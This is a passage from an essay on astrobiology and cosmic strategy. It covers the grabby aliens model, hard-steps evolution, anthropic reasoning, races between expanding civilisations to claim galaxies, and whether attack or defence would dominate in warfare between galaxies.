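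Suppose the agent in the example is certain that an unseen enemy will attack it in the second step, whatever the agent does, with an even chance of success. The probability that an unseen agent acts is then 100 per cent, far above the threshold. But the attack halves the agent's chance of reaching the third step whichever course it takes, and the agent still gains about 0.36 steps by striking the aggressor.

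Korhonen's witness, which punishes only those who strike, is a more serious worry. If this witness always succeeds, nobody helps, and even a peaceful neighbour hits back if it survives a strike, the decision under Dam's other numbers depends on estimates of how likely the neighbour is to attack unprovoked and how likely such a witness is to exist.

| Chance that the neighbour will attack | Striking is better only if the chance of a punishing witness is below |
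|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 99% |

If the neighbour has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, striking first gains nothing even without a witness, which agrees with the two-player threshold for a strike that misses one time in ten. At 20 per cent, a modest chance of punishment is enough to prevent a strike. When the neighbour is certain to attack, almost no threat of punishment can prevent one, because the agent will probably die anyway. The possibility of unseen witnesses is therefore a good reason not to attack on suspicion, which is the kind of attack Korhonen had in mind, but it gives an agent little reason to avoid fighting a proven aggressor.

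Dam would object that nothing the agent has observed supports one estimate of the unseen parties over another. That is a fair warning about false precision. But in almost any decision, hidden parties might reward one choice and punish the other, and an agent that always gave the least favourable possibility an even chance could never rely on what it knew. An agent that has some reason to think witnesses are more common than secret protectors can use that estimate and may find that it has a clear best choice. It can't get the estimate from facts about its neighbour, however many it has.

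## Grabby civilisations and the date of first contact

Dam's agent cannot learn from its neighbour how many other parties exist, but it might find evidence elsewhere. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate the number of expanding civilisations from today's date, the history of life on Earth and the lack of anything artificial in the sky. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the regions it occupies and stops new civilisations arising there. A quiet civilisation doesn't expand or visibly alter its surroundings. Their press release, *Grabby Aliens* (2021), says that aliens are real and we have enough data to roughly locate some of them. That claim is much too confident, but their argument is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate the date of first contact.

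### Hard steps

The argument starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime, though he saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet like Earth has, and that Earth is one of the few places where it happened in time. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) trace this reasoning but dispute his conclusion in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

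What makes it slow, on this view, is a small number of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Suppose that a planet needs n of them in a fixed order, and that once the previous step has happened, step i has a small chance rᵢ of happening in each billion years. Over T billion years, the chance of completing one step is about r₁T. For two steps it is about r₁r₂T²/2, because they also have to come in the right order. For n steps it is about

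r₁r₂…rₙTⁿ / n!

The chance therefore rises with the nth power of the time available. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life.

Hanson and colleagues point out that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. Any one cell is extremely unlikely to acquire them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

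On the lucky planets that complete all n steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. On average they divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n. They put Earth's habitable period at about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain for complex life, which gives 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives 12.5 steps by the same formula. They settle on 6 as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. A much better estimate isn't possible with only two intervals from a single planet.

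### Why humans look early

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable for as long as the stars shine, the power law implies that nearly all advanced life will appear on them, in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues combine the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long planets last. They find that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

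Their explanation is that most of these latecomers will never appear. Grabby civilisations will fill the universe within a few billion years, and after that nobody can arise under an empty sky. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have arrived before then. This requires humans to be early, but not first, as Berezin supposed they were.

### Estimating the three parameters

One of the model's three parameters is the power n. Hanson and colleagues apply it to regions as large as galaxies, so that the chance that a grabby civilisation has started in a given region by date t rises as (t/k)ⁿ, if no other civilisation has taken the region first.

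The constant k sets how often grabby civilisations appear, and it is estimated from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Humans are not grabby and may never be, but might become so within ten million years, which is soon on this scale. Our date is therefore a reasonable sample of the dates at which such civilisations start. Since one sample could come from anywhere in the distribution, the estimate treats humanity as equally likely to be at any rank, from earliest to latest.

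The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which Robin Hanson and his co-authors estimate from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. Given the other two parameters, these civilisations already hold much of the universe, and any territory we could see would usually look far larger than the full Moon. We would probably see some if they expanded slowly, but few observers see them before they arrive if they expand at nearly the speed of light. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly, and Hanson and his co-authors conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed.

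### What the model predicts

On these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density used in the estimates, a sphere containing that many would have a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. Our descendants could meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

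That range runs approximately from the lower quartile of a scenario with n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of light speed to the upper quartile of one with n = 6 and expansion at half of light speed, so contact could come outside it. The chance of a meeting reaches one per cent after 6 million years in the faster scenario and after 19 million in the slower one. Even in the faster scenario, the chance is only about one in six million per century.

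These dates also assume that our descendants expand at the same speed and meet the other civilisation partway. If humans stay at home, the other civilisation has to travel the whole distance, and the wait grows to roughly 400 million to 4 billion years, using the model's conversion between distance and time.

The model also limits how many quiet civilisations we should expect. If one civilisation in R becomes grabby, a larger R means more quiet ones, because the estimates fix the number of grabby ones. With n = 6, R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect one other civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy. It has to exceed 10 million before we should expect one to be active now, if each lasts a million years. A Galaxy with a million civilisations, like the one in Korhonen's example, would need an R of about ten trillion.

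This is hard to reconcile with the dark forest hypothesis. Anyone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of spreading through space should doubt that hidden hunters or witnesses are nearby, because a crowded Galaxy would imply that almost no civilisation ever expands beyond it.

### How much warning an empty sky gives

An empty sky rules out visible civilisations whose light has had time to reach us, but not those that began expanding too recently for us to see. Suppose one began expanding 100 million light-years away, 99 million years ago, at 99 per cent of light speed. Its front would now be about two million light-years from Earth, closer than the Andromeda galaxy, but our telescopes would still show its home region untouched. The first light from its expansion would arrive in a million years, and its probes about a million years after that.

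The table gives the warning time, from the earlier formula D(1/v − 1), for expansions that start 100 million light-years away. It also gives the share of the space reached by a civilisation's light that the civilisation has not yet reached.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Warning | Space its light has reached but it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 million years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100 million years | 87.5% |
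| 90% | 11 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 1 million years | 3% |

The last column is 1 − v³ because, ignoring the expansion of the universe, after T years the civilisation's light fills a sphere with a radius of T light-years and the civilisation itself fills one with a radius of vT light-years. At 99 per cent of light speed, the civilisation has already occupied almost every place from which it could be seen. Nearly all independent observers therefore see no sign of such a civilisation, whether or not one is on its way. This makes the empty sky good evidence against slow expanders but very weak evidence against fast ones.

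A million years is about two hundred times as long as recorded history, so people alive today have little to worry about. An agent that hopes to last for billions of years might be more concerned. By the time the first light from an expanding civilisation arrives, a front moving at 99 per cent of light speed has already covered 99 per cent of the distance, leaving little to claim in that direction.

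All this assumes that we would recognise an occupied region. Hanson and colleagues allow that the difference might be subtle, in which case we can't infer from the empty sky how fast anyone expands. Astronomers could then look for the borders of territories, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. Ivliev also questions whether we would notice an occupied region. The G-HAT survey searched data from the infrared satellite WISE for galaxies in which someone was turning much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. Ivliev takes this as evidence against civilisations that use most of a galaxy's energy, but not against machines that spread quietly and use little.

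### What grabby civilisations do to others

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes grabby civilisations as preventing advanced life like us from appearing in their territory. The model needs only a weaker assumption. Other civilisations may arise there, but they would see that the territory was already occupied, and so don't count as grabby. Under either assumption, no civilisation arising after the deadline would see a universe that looked empty.

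The occupiers could therefore exterminate other life, as berserkers would, or use up its planets, as Berezin's expander would. They could also manage inhabited worlds as open nature reserves. The model excludes only a hidden reserve, whose keepers make the sky look empty. Even if the model is correct, we can't infer from it whether advanced minds are hostile, indifferent or restrained, or whether two grabby civilisations would fight or keep a peaceful border when they meet.

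Hanson and colleagues expect some civilisations to expand because of selection, whatever their individual members want. On Earth, species and cultures that move into empty territory tend to multiply, and coordinating a halt over great distances would be hard. Like Walton's argument about evolving machines, this argument better explains why an expansion would continue than why it would start. It also applies better to rival colonies than to a singleton, which might be able to stop itself. But the model needs only about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies.

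### Are humans early at all?

The estimate of how early humanity arrived depends heavily on the power law. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) used a similar model without the power law and found that, if nobody expands, humanity has arrived only slightly before the average date for civilisations at our stage.

The argument also depends on small, long-lived stars being suitable for life. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, n = 6 still places humans in roughly the first tenth of all advanced life, but that is only mildly surprising. The fact that we orbit the Sun rather than a smaller star gives some reason to doubt that small stars are good places for life. With a deadline, small stars would no longer benefit from their longer lifetimes, but they would still outnumber large ones. If small and large stars were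 equally suitable, at least 19 out of 20 civilisations that beat the deadline should live around stars that outlast the Sun.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put a similar argument into a formula. If N_G observers live around stars like the Sun and N_M around red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, the probability of our finding ourselves where we are is proportional to

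N_G / (N_G + N_M).

Our position is therefore evidence against red dwarfs hosting the large majority of life. But red dwarfs and other stars could still host similar amounts of life in total, and most of the life around red dwarfs could lie far in the future.

Hanson and colleagues partly answer this by repeating their calculation with a strong bias towards larger stars. Humans still rank in the first one per cent if n is above 1.5 and some planets last more than a trillion years. Removing the puzzle requires excluding small stars almost completely. They think doing so assumes that life must follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for instance, might avoid many of the problems astronomers expect on planets around small stars.

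### Doubts about hard steps

Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps, or especially unlikely stages, on the way to humans. On their account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for complex life.

Supporters of hard steps look for innovations that happened only once, such as the origin of cells with nuclei. Mills and colleagues reply that other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out, or that the first lineage may have kept out later ones. For example, the structures plants use for photosynthesis came from bacteria that a larger cell captured long ago. The ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, captured different bacteria about 100 million years ago, although biologists had widely believed that such a capture happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they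 had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about the second capture.

If Mills and colleagues are right, a planet that lasts a hundred times longer than intelligent life needs to evolve is not much more likely to produce it, and humans may not be early. Civilisations should then be more common, which would make the silence harder to explain. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to hard steps but have not disproved them.

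Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps but finds fewer of them. He adds delays, during which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. About half a billion years passed, for example, between the evolution of photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the lasting rise of oxygen in the air. If H is the habitable period and Δ the total delay, the last of n steps comes on average at

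(nH + Δ) / (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period, which Watson takes to be about 5.7 billion years. That timing gives n = 4 with no delay and about 2.7 with a delay of 1.5 billion years.

That weakens the case that humans are early but doesn't eliminate it. Even with n = 2 and no planet lasting beyond 20 billion years, Hanson and colleagues place humans within about the first 8 per cent of advanced life to appear, or the first 12 per cent if they favour larger stars.

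Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, also identify two main obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that a code is useless without something to interpret it, so both must develop together. For example, a genome contains the instructions for building the molecules that read it. Carter originally suggested much the same two steps. Prokopenko and colleagues present their proposal as a conjecture. A transition that is difficult in their sense may not have the constant chance per year that the power law requires. If it does, and n is 2, ten times as much habitable time makes advanced life only a hundred times as likely, not a million times.

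Astronomers may be able to test for hard steps by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. Watson thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, so he predicts that they will almost certainly not find another planet with an atmosphere like Earth's. If no step is hard, most planets where life begins and lasts should eventually have oxygen. Oxygen can build up without life, so finding it together with a gas that reacts with it, such as methane, would be stronger evidence of life.

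### How to count observers

Our early date is surprising only if we accept the self-sampling assumption, which is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the civilisations that will ever arise. The rival self-indication assumption favours hypotheses that give observers like us more chances to exist.

Suppose that in an open universe nobody expands and a hundred civilisations arise, one at our date and 99 later. In a grabby universe, a grabby civilisation expands and stops the later 99 from arising. Under self-sampling, our date has a one per cent chance in the open universe and is certain in the grabby one, so it favours the grabby universe by 100 to 1. Self-indication also gives the open universe a hundred times more weight because it contains a hundred times as many civilisations, and the two effects cancel. Our date is then not evidence for either universe, because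 each has exactly one civilisation at that date.

Self-indication also affects estimates of humanity's prospects. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) write the rate at which expanding civilisations appear as the rate for civilisations at our stage multiplied by q, the fraction that later expand. Self-indication raises the rate for civilisations at our stage, but we see no expanding civilisations, which limits the product, so q has to be small. Hanson and colleagues likewise note that self-indication favours large values of R, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations. We should then expect more quiet neighbours and a smaller chance that we will become grabby.

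Brewer and colleagues prefer a rule that multiplies the chance that a particular observer exists by the chance of picking that observer from everyone who exists. In the example, this rule gives the same result as self-sampling if we count civilisations. But they argue for counting individuals, which brings back Olum's problem about the founders of large civilisations, because the grabby universe also contains the expanding civilisation's inhabitants. If that civilisation has as many inhabitants as a million ordinary ones, a random individual in the grabby universe has about one chance in a million of belonging to a civilisation like ours, compared with one in a hundred in the open universe. The evidence then favours the open universe by about 10,000 to 1.

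Hanson and colleagues avoid this result because they compare humans only with civilisations that are just starting to expand. But if nobody can agree on whom to count, the date humans appeared is weak evidence that grabby aliens exist.

### The possibility that life is simply rare

We may not have heard from other civilisations because there are very few of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this lack of contact seems puzzling largely because people put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. They use a range of values for each factor instead, because estimates of some, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, differ by many powers of ten.

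An average can hide a large chance that the Galaxy has no other civilisations. Suppose the expected number of others is equally likely to be a thousand or one-thousandth. The probability that there are none is then about one half, even though the average is about 500, which on its own would make an empty Galaxy look almost impossible.

Our own existence does little to rule out the low estimates. Brewer and colleagues show that if the universe has N suitable sites and observers arise at each with probability p, the chance that anyone exists at all is

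1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is close to one whenever p is much larger than 1/N, so we learn from our existence only that p is probably not far below 1/N. If the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, we could easily be the only civilisation in the observable part.

Grabby civilisations are also rare in the grabby model, at one per million galaxies, but at that density there would eventually be nearly a million of them within the observable universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's calculation allows for the possibility that there are none besides us. Extreme rarity would explain the silence without any assumption about how advanced minds behave, but not why we are early. Even a lone civilisation would be more likely to appear around a long-lived star in the far future, if planets there are habitable and the power law holds.

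The grabby model therefore has an advantage over simple rarity only if humans are early and the self-sampling argument is sound. Both claims are doubtful, and rarity seems the safer explanation for now. Neither gives us much reason to fear a neighbour in our own Galaxy, unless almost no civilisation ever becomes grabby. But if the grabby model is right, an agent that had searched the whole Galaxy and found nobody could lose everything beyond it to a rival that started millions of light-years away.

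## The race for galaxies and the meeting of two expanding powers

An agent that was content with one star might still settle other galaxies to stop a rival from taking them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty. Each worries that another will gather the resources of many galaxies and use them against it. Each also expects the others to share this worry and to see its defensive expansion as an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that, because expanding takes so little effort, none of them has a good reason to hold back.

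Civilisations that race to claim empty territory because they fear rivals are in a Hobbesian trap. A first strike requires a known target, but a civilisation can expand out of fear of rivals that it has never detected and that may not exist.

An agent with no wish to grow is better off expanding if

pH > E + R,

where p is the chance that expanding stops a rival from harming it, H is that harm, E is the effort of expanding, and R is the expected harm that expansion itself brings. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that E is tiny, but they leave out R. Suppose that p is one in a million and H is the agent's destruction. If expanding has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a colony that destroys its founder, the agent is safer at home.

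A civilization's rivals might also come from within it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a ruling group could fill the universe with "police probes" so that no dissidents could escape and build a power base elsewhere. The physicist S. Jay Olson similarly argues in *Capturing the cosmos* that committed opponents of expansion would have to occupy every world themselves, use as little of each as possible, and keep everyone else out, because a single launch during a brief lapse would undo a thousand-year ban.

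Guards of this kind wouldn't need to kill anybody and could leave a living planet alone until somebody there tried to launch a probe. A power that expanded out of fear might therefore treat other life better than Berezin's indifferent expander would. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that such guards could already be here.

### Launching from a single star

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with taking Mercury apart. A square kilometre of solar panels powers machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. These send back power for more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the planet is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light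 into useful power.

Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, then shoot probes straight at other galaxies. Because the launchers supply the speed, a probe carries only the fuel it needs to brake. The mass at launch for each kilogram that lands is

exp(artanh(v) / u),

where v is the probe's speed and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of light speed. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04. Braking from half of light speed then takes about a million kilograms at launch for every kilogram that lands, and braking from 80 per cent takes about a million million.

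The plan is feasible because the payload is small. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and contains everything needed to build an oak and more acorns.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
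|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

On arrival, each machine builds a swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. If the smallest workable machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in a 1980 design, collecting the energy for the fusion launches would take 11,400 years, still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

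Dust is a bigger problem than energy. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to survive the longest trip, and round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so by the same formula, ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. Nobody has yet built anything like the 30-gram machine.

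If the plan to send probes between galaxies works, the Fermi paradox becomes harder to resolve. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg expect almost any civilisation with the resources of a star or two to expand, if only for fear of rivals. Either such civilisations are extremely rare, or their probes are here but well hidden, or fear is a weaker motive than Armstrong and Sandberg think.

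### How expanding civilisations fill space

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) treats expanding civilisations like bubbles in boiling water. They appear at random places and grow at a steady speed until they meet. Physicists had already worked out the mathematics of this process for phase transitions in the early universe, in which bubbles of a new state of matter and energy spread through the old one.

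The chance that a given place is still free at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′).

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appeared at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them would have filled by now if unobstructed. The integral is the average number of civilisations that would have reached a given point by now. If that number is one, 37 per cent of space is still free, and if it is two, 14 per cent is.

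In Olson's basic scenario, civilisations expand at half the speed of light, and a new one appears every billion years in each 100 cubic gigalight-years (a gigalight-year is a billion light-years). About 88 per cent of the universe would already be occupied. A civilisation that starts today would end up with 0.31 cubic gigalight-years on average, roughly 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster. Without rivals, it would get about 2,400 cubic gigalight-years. The earliest civilisations could expect hundreds of times as much as one that starts today.

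Olson offers this scenario only as a convenient illustration. Our failure to see any occupied space is strong evidence against it, because occupied space would be visible from more than 99 per cent of the places that were still free. A faster scenario fits this observation better. If probes move at 94 per cent of light speed and wait 800 million years before visibly changing a galaxy, almost 99 per cent of the universe could be occupied now, but signs of this would be visible from only one in forty of the remaining places.

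When different kinds of civilisation compete, each kind's share of space depends on how common it is multiplied by the cube of its expansion speed. A kind that expands ten times as fast can be a thousand times as rare and take the same share. Olson compares rare civilisations that expand at half of light speed with others that expand at one per cent of light speed but are 100,000 times as common. The two kinds should divide space about equally, so each fast civilisation should hold roughly 100,000 times as much as each slow one. A few unrestrained civilisations could hold most of the universe even if nearly all advanced minds were restrained.

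Expanding faster isn't always the best strategy, though. Olson compares civilisations that expand at 52 per cent of light speed but take 100 million years to develop what they reach with others that expand at 50 per cent and take only 10 million. Civilisations that start early do better with the faster expansion because they have room to travel far, while late starters do better with the shorter delay because rivals will soon block their expansion anyway.

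The civilisations in the model take resources and use them. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes controlling as many resources as possible as an instrumental goal of such life. But fleets of guards that used almost no resources would spread in the same pattern, and nobody would see them.

### What a head start is worth

In a simpler case, two neighbours have homes 100 million light-years apart in space that is not expanding, and both spread at half of light speed. If one starts 10 million years earlier, it covers 5 million light-years before the other sets out. They then split the remaining 95 million equally and meet 52.5 million light-years from the first one's home. The head start, about two thousand times as long as recorded human history, moves the border from the midpoint by only 2.5 per cent of the distance between them.

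If the two homes are a distance D apart, both powers expand at speed v and the first has a lead of L, they meet (D + vL)/2 from the first power's home on the line between them. The first power needs a lead of D/v, which is 200 million years here, to take the other's home before the other starts expanding. The full border is a hyperboloid that curves around the latecomer. The latecomer's share of distant space is (D − vL)/(2D), which is 47.5 per cent for a lead of 10 million years, 25 per cent for 100 million and 2.5 per cent for 190 million.

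A lead of 10 million years therefore makes little difference against a neighbour at this distance, but a lead of a few hundred million years can be decisive. Leads that long are not unusual between planets that formed billions of years apart. Early starters gain even more in Olson's crowded universe, because latecomers must also compete with every civilization that started in between.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, applies the same geometry to our expanding universe. In this scenario, a young civilisation is about to launch its first probes when it sees another just beginning to expand. The other civilisation has kept expanding since that light left it. The table uses Olson's formulas for a rival that started three billion light-years away. Volumes are again in cubes a billion light-years on a side.

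| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Final volume with no rival | Final volume with the rival | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 50% | 2,440 | 860 | 35% |
| 75% | 8,230 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 14,200 | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

Technology that lets both sides expand faster helps us, as the latecomer, only up to about three-quarters of light speed. Above that speed it helps the rival more, and at 99 per cent of light speed we end up with less than we would at 30 per cent. Distance offers little protection, because light from a more distant rival takes longer to reach us, which gives the rival more time to expand before we see it. Across a wide range of speeds, moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to eight billion light-years away less than doubles what is left for us.

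Two rivals could block the latecomer in every direction. If both started three billion light-years away and appeared at right angles in the sky, the latecomer would be trapped at any speed above 76 per cent of light speed. If they were on opposite sides, the threshold would be 29 per cent. Olson calls these best cases because they assume that the latecomer spots each rival at the earliest stage and that there are no rivals it can't see.

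All this assumes that everyone reaches the same top speed. If speeds differ, faster probes can overtake slower ones that launched earlier. Olson compares probes travelling at 50 and 51 per cent of light speed to the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The faster ones arrive about 100,000 years sooner. At those speeds, they make up a century's head start after 2,550 light-years, and a 10-million-year head start after 255 million light-years. Whoever launches first from a planet therefore has a motive to stop anyone else there from launching, and Olson worries that a sufficiently fanatical group might turn to violence.

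### Racing and waste

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks how colonists would behave if nobody could enforce a claim to an unsettled star. A colony can keep its resources for its own future or use them to launch more ships. Colonies that put too little into launching ships fall behind, so after many generations the leading edge contains only those whose strategy gives the highest sustainable average speed, whatever the first colonists wanted.

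According to Hanson, ships at the leading edge multiply rapidly around stars and die in huge numbers between them. Further back, where more stars are already taken, colonists stay longer, grow more slowly, launch slower ships and settle for a wider range of sites. He predicts used-up systems and many wrecked ships, with an occasional untouched system like ours in a large, almost lifeless region.

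Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula gives an idea of how much energy a race could waste. For each kilogram that lands, an antimatter probe needs about 107 kilograms at launch if it travels at 99 per cent of light speed, and about 810 if it travels at 99.9 per cent. Each kilogram launched also takes 3.5 times as much energy at the higher speed. In total, the faster probe takes about 27 times as much energy and arrives 0.9 per cent sooner, which is 900,000 years over a distance of 100 million light-years. That is enough to win a galaxy from a rival, but a civilisation with no rivals would gain very little from it.

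A singleton that faced no race could use the slower probe and save energy. It would still have some reason to hurry because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. With the horizon in Olson's model, about one part in 5.6 billion of the reachable volume is lost each year, so a singleton that spent a thousand years planning would lose less than a five-millionth of it. But a singleton can't be certain that it has no rivals in other galaxies, so it might race even if there are none.

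Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's argument depends on many generations of colonies, each making a short jump. Their plan puts as few as two jumps between the founder and any colony, so selection has almost no time to work. This is a good answer if the founder can prevent anyone else from launching. If it has competitors, the plan might lose to a faster one. A probe that lands at one star needs most of 100,000 years to fill a large galaxy, and a competitor that aimed a probe at every star could start thousands of years later and still take most of the stars.

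How much energy expanding powers use in a race for galaxies depends on what limits their speed. If dust makes travel above 80 per cent of light speed infeasible, every serious power can reach that limit with a few hours of a star's energy, and using more gains nothing. A power that cared about art or happiness could then expand as fast as one that cared only about expanding, and devote its galaxies to those ends afterwards. If more energy always adds a little more speed, the powers could use up nearly all their resources in the race.

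### Attack and defence between galaxies

Olson assumes that nobody retakes occupied space, because every expanding civilisation has already reached the limits of technology. If this assumption is wrong, arriving first is a much smaller advantage.

Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that civilisations in different galaxies would have trouble conquering one another. An attacker could use lasers, near-light-speed missiles or invasion ships. Millidge warns that the essay is not by a physicist.

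A laser gives no warning, because the beam arrives with the first light that could reveal it. But an attacker in Andromeda sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to get here, so it must predict its target's movement over five million years. Stars are predictable enough to hit, but a free-floating habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period would end up about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun away from its expected position.

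Missiles can correct their course, and at 90 per cent of light speed each kilogram of missile carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. Defenders could spread into billions of small habitats, so that no single hit mattered much, or put dust in the missiles' path. The effect of dust grains that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated would then help the defenders, although a missile's wreckage would keep coming at the same speed.

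Invasion ships have to stop when they arrive. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the essay's explanation that they must carry their own braking fuel because they can't count on a friendly launcher at their destination. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, an invader travelling at 80 per cent of light speed would have to launch about 450,000 tonnes for every tonne that landed, while the defender would have a whole galaxy's resources nearby.

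At a tenth of light speed, the same rocket needs only 3.3 tonnes at launch for each tonne that lands, but the slower trip gives a defender more warning. If the invader launched from Andromeda, a defender who saw the launch would have 22.5 million years to prepare, compared with 625,000 at the higher speed. An invader might also send a few tiny self-replicating machines and hope that nobody noticed them until they had multiplied, in which case the amount of mass that landed would hardly matter.

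*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of Millidge's physics, finds that the conclusion may hold but several of the steps do not. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats from lasers behind a giant black hole, but the black hole's gravity would bend and focus the light. The review also describes a defence in which lasers push missiles off course. It gives the defender about 4,000 seconds to act against a missile that is a light-hour away and moving at 90 per cent of light speed, but that is the missile's full flight time. Light from the missile takes an hour to arrive, so a defender who first sees it at that distance has only 400 seconds left. To have 4,000 seconds, the defender must detect it ten light-hours out.

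There are other reasons to doubt that defence would win. The most efficient structures for collecting energy may be large and slow to move, so a power that had to live in small habitats that could dodge attacks would collect less energy from its territory. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could also concentrate its forces on one defended galaxy.

The worst possibility is a weapon that triggers a disaster much larger than itself. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation spread over one or several star systems, including supernovae and accidents while engineering stars. If somebody could cause such disasters on purpose, spreading out within a galaxy might not be enough to protect a civilisation.

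On balance, defenders seem to have the advantage over an attacker that wants to take a galaxy and use it, but it is much less clear that they could protect the galaxy from an attacker that only wanted to ruin it.

### War, division or merger

Olson leaves out both sharing and fighting, but suggests that powers with simple, fixed aims may be predictable enough for game theory. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect to get 40 per cent of the total by fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. If one power had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 56 per cent and its opponent 24, so both would still prefer many possible divisions to war.

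Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning a war. If both believed they had a 70 per cent chance, each would demand at least 56 per cent of what they were dividing, and no division could satisfy both. Powers that know each other only from light that left long ago could easily make this mistake. In the dark forest argument, waiting is so dangerous because the other side's technology may advance explosively. This would be less of a problem if both powers had reached the limits of technology, and an agreement that suited them when they met would probably still suit them a million years later.

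A power that aimed to exterminate everyone else would have little interest in a border. The same might be true of a power that cared intensely about how others used their galaxies, for instance because it believed the others were filling those galaxies with suffering.

A defender could also threaten to destroy what it couldn't keep. If it could burn nine-tenths of its territory before losing it, an attacker with an even chance of winning could expect to gain only 5 per cent of the territory's value, minus its losses in the war. Such threats would help keep borders stable. But an aggressor that could ruin galaxies from a distance could use the same kind of threat to demand tribute.

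Neither threat is automatically credible, since carrying it out would not recover what was lost. A power could build machines that would carry it out regardless, or it might prefer a galaxy destroyed to one its enemy controls. Its opponent could build machines that never gave in to extortion, and if both did so, they might cause destruction that neither wanted. The powers' homes could do little to prevent this. A message and a reply across 100 million light-years take 200 million years, so the colonies on the border would have to negotiate for themselves.

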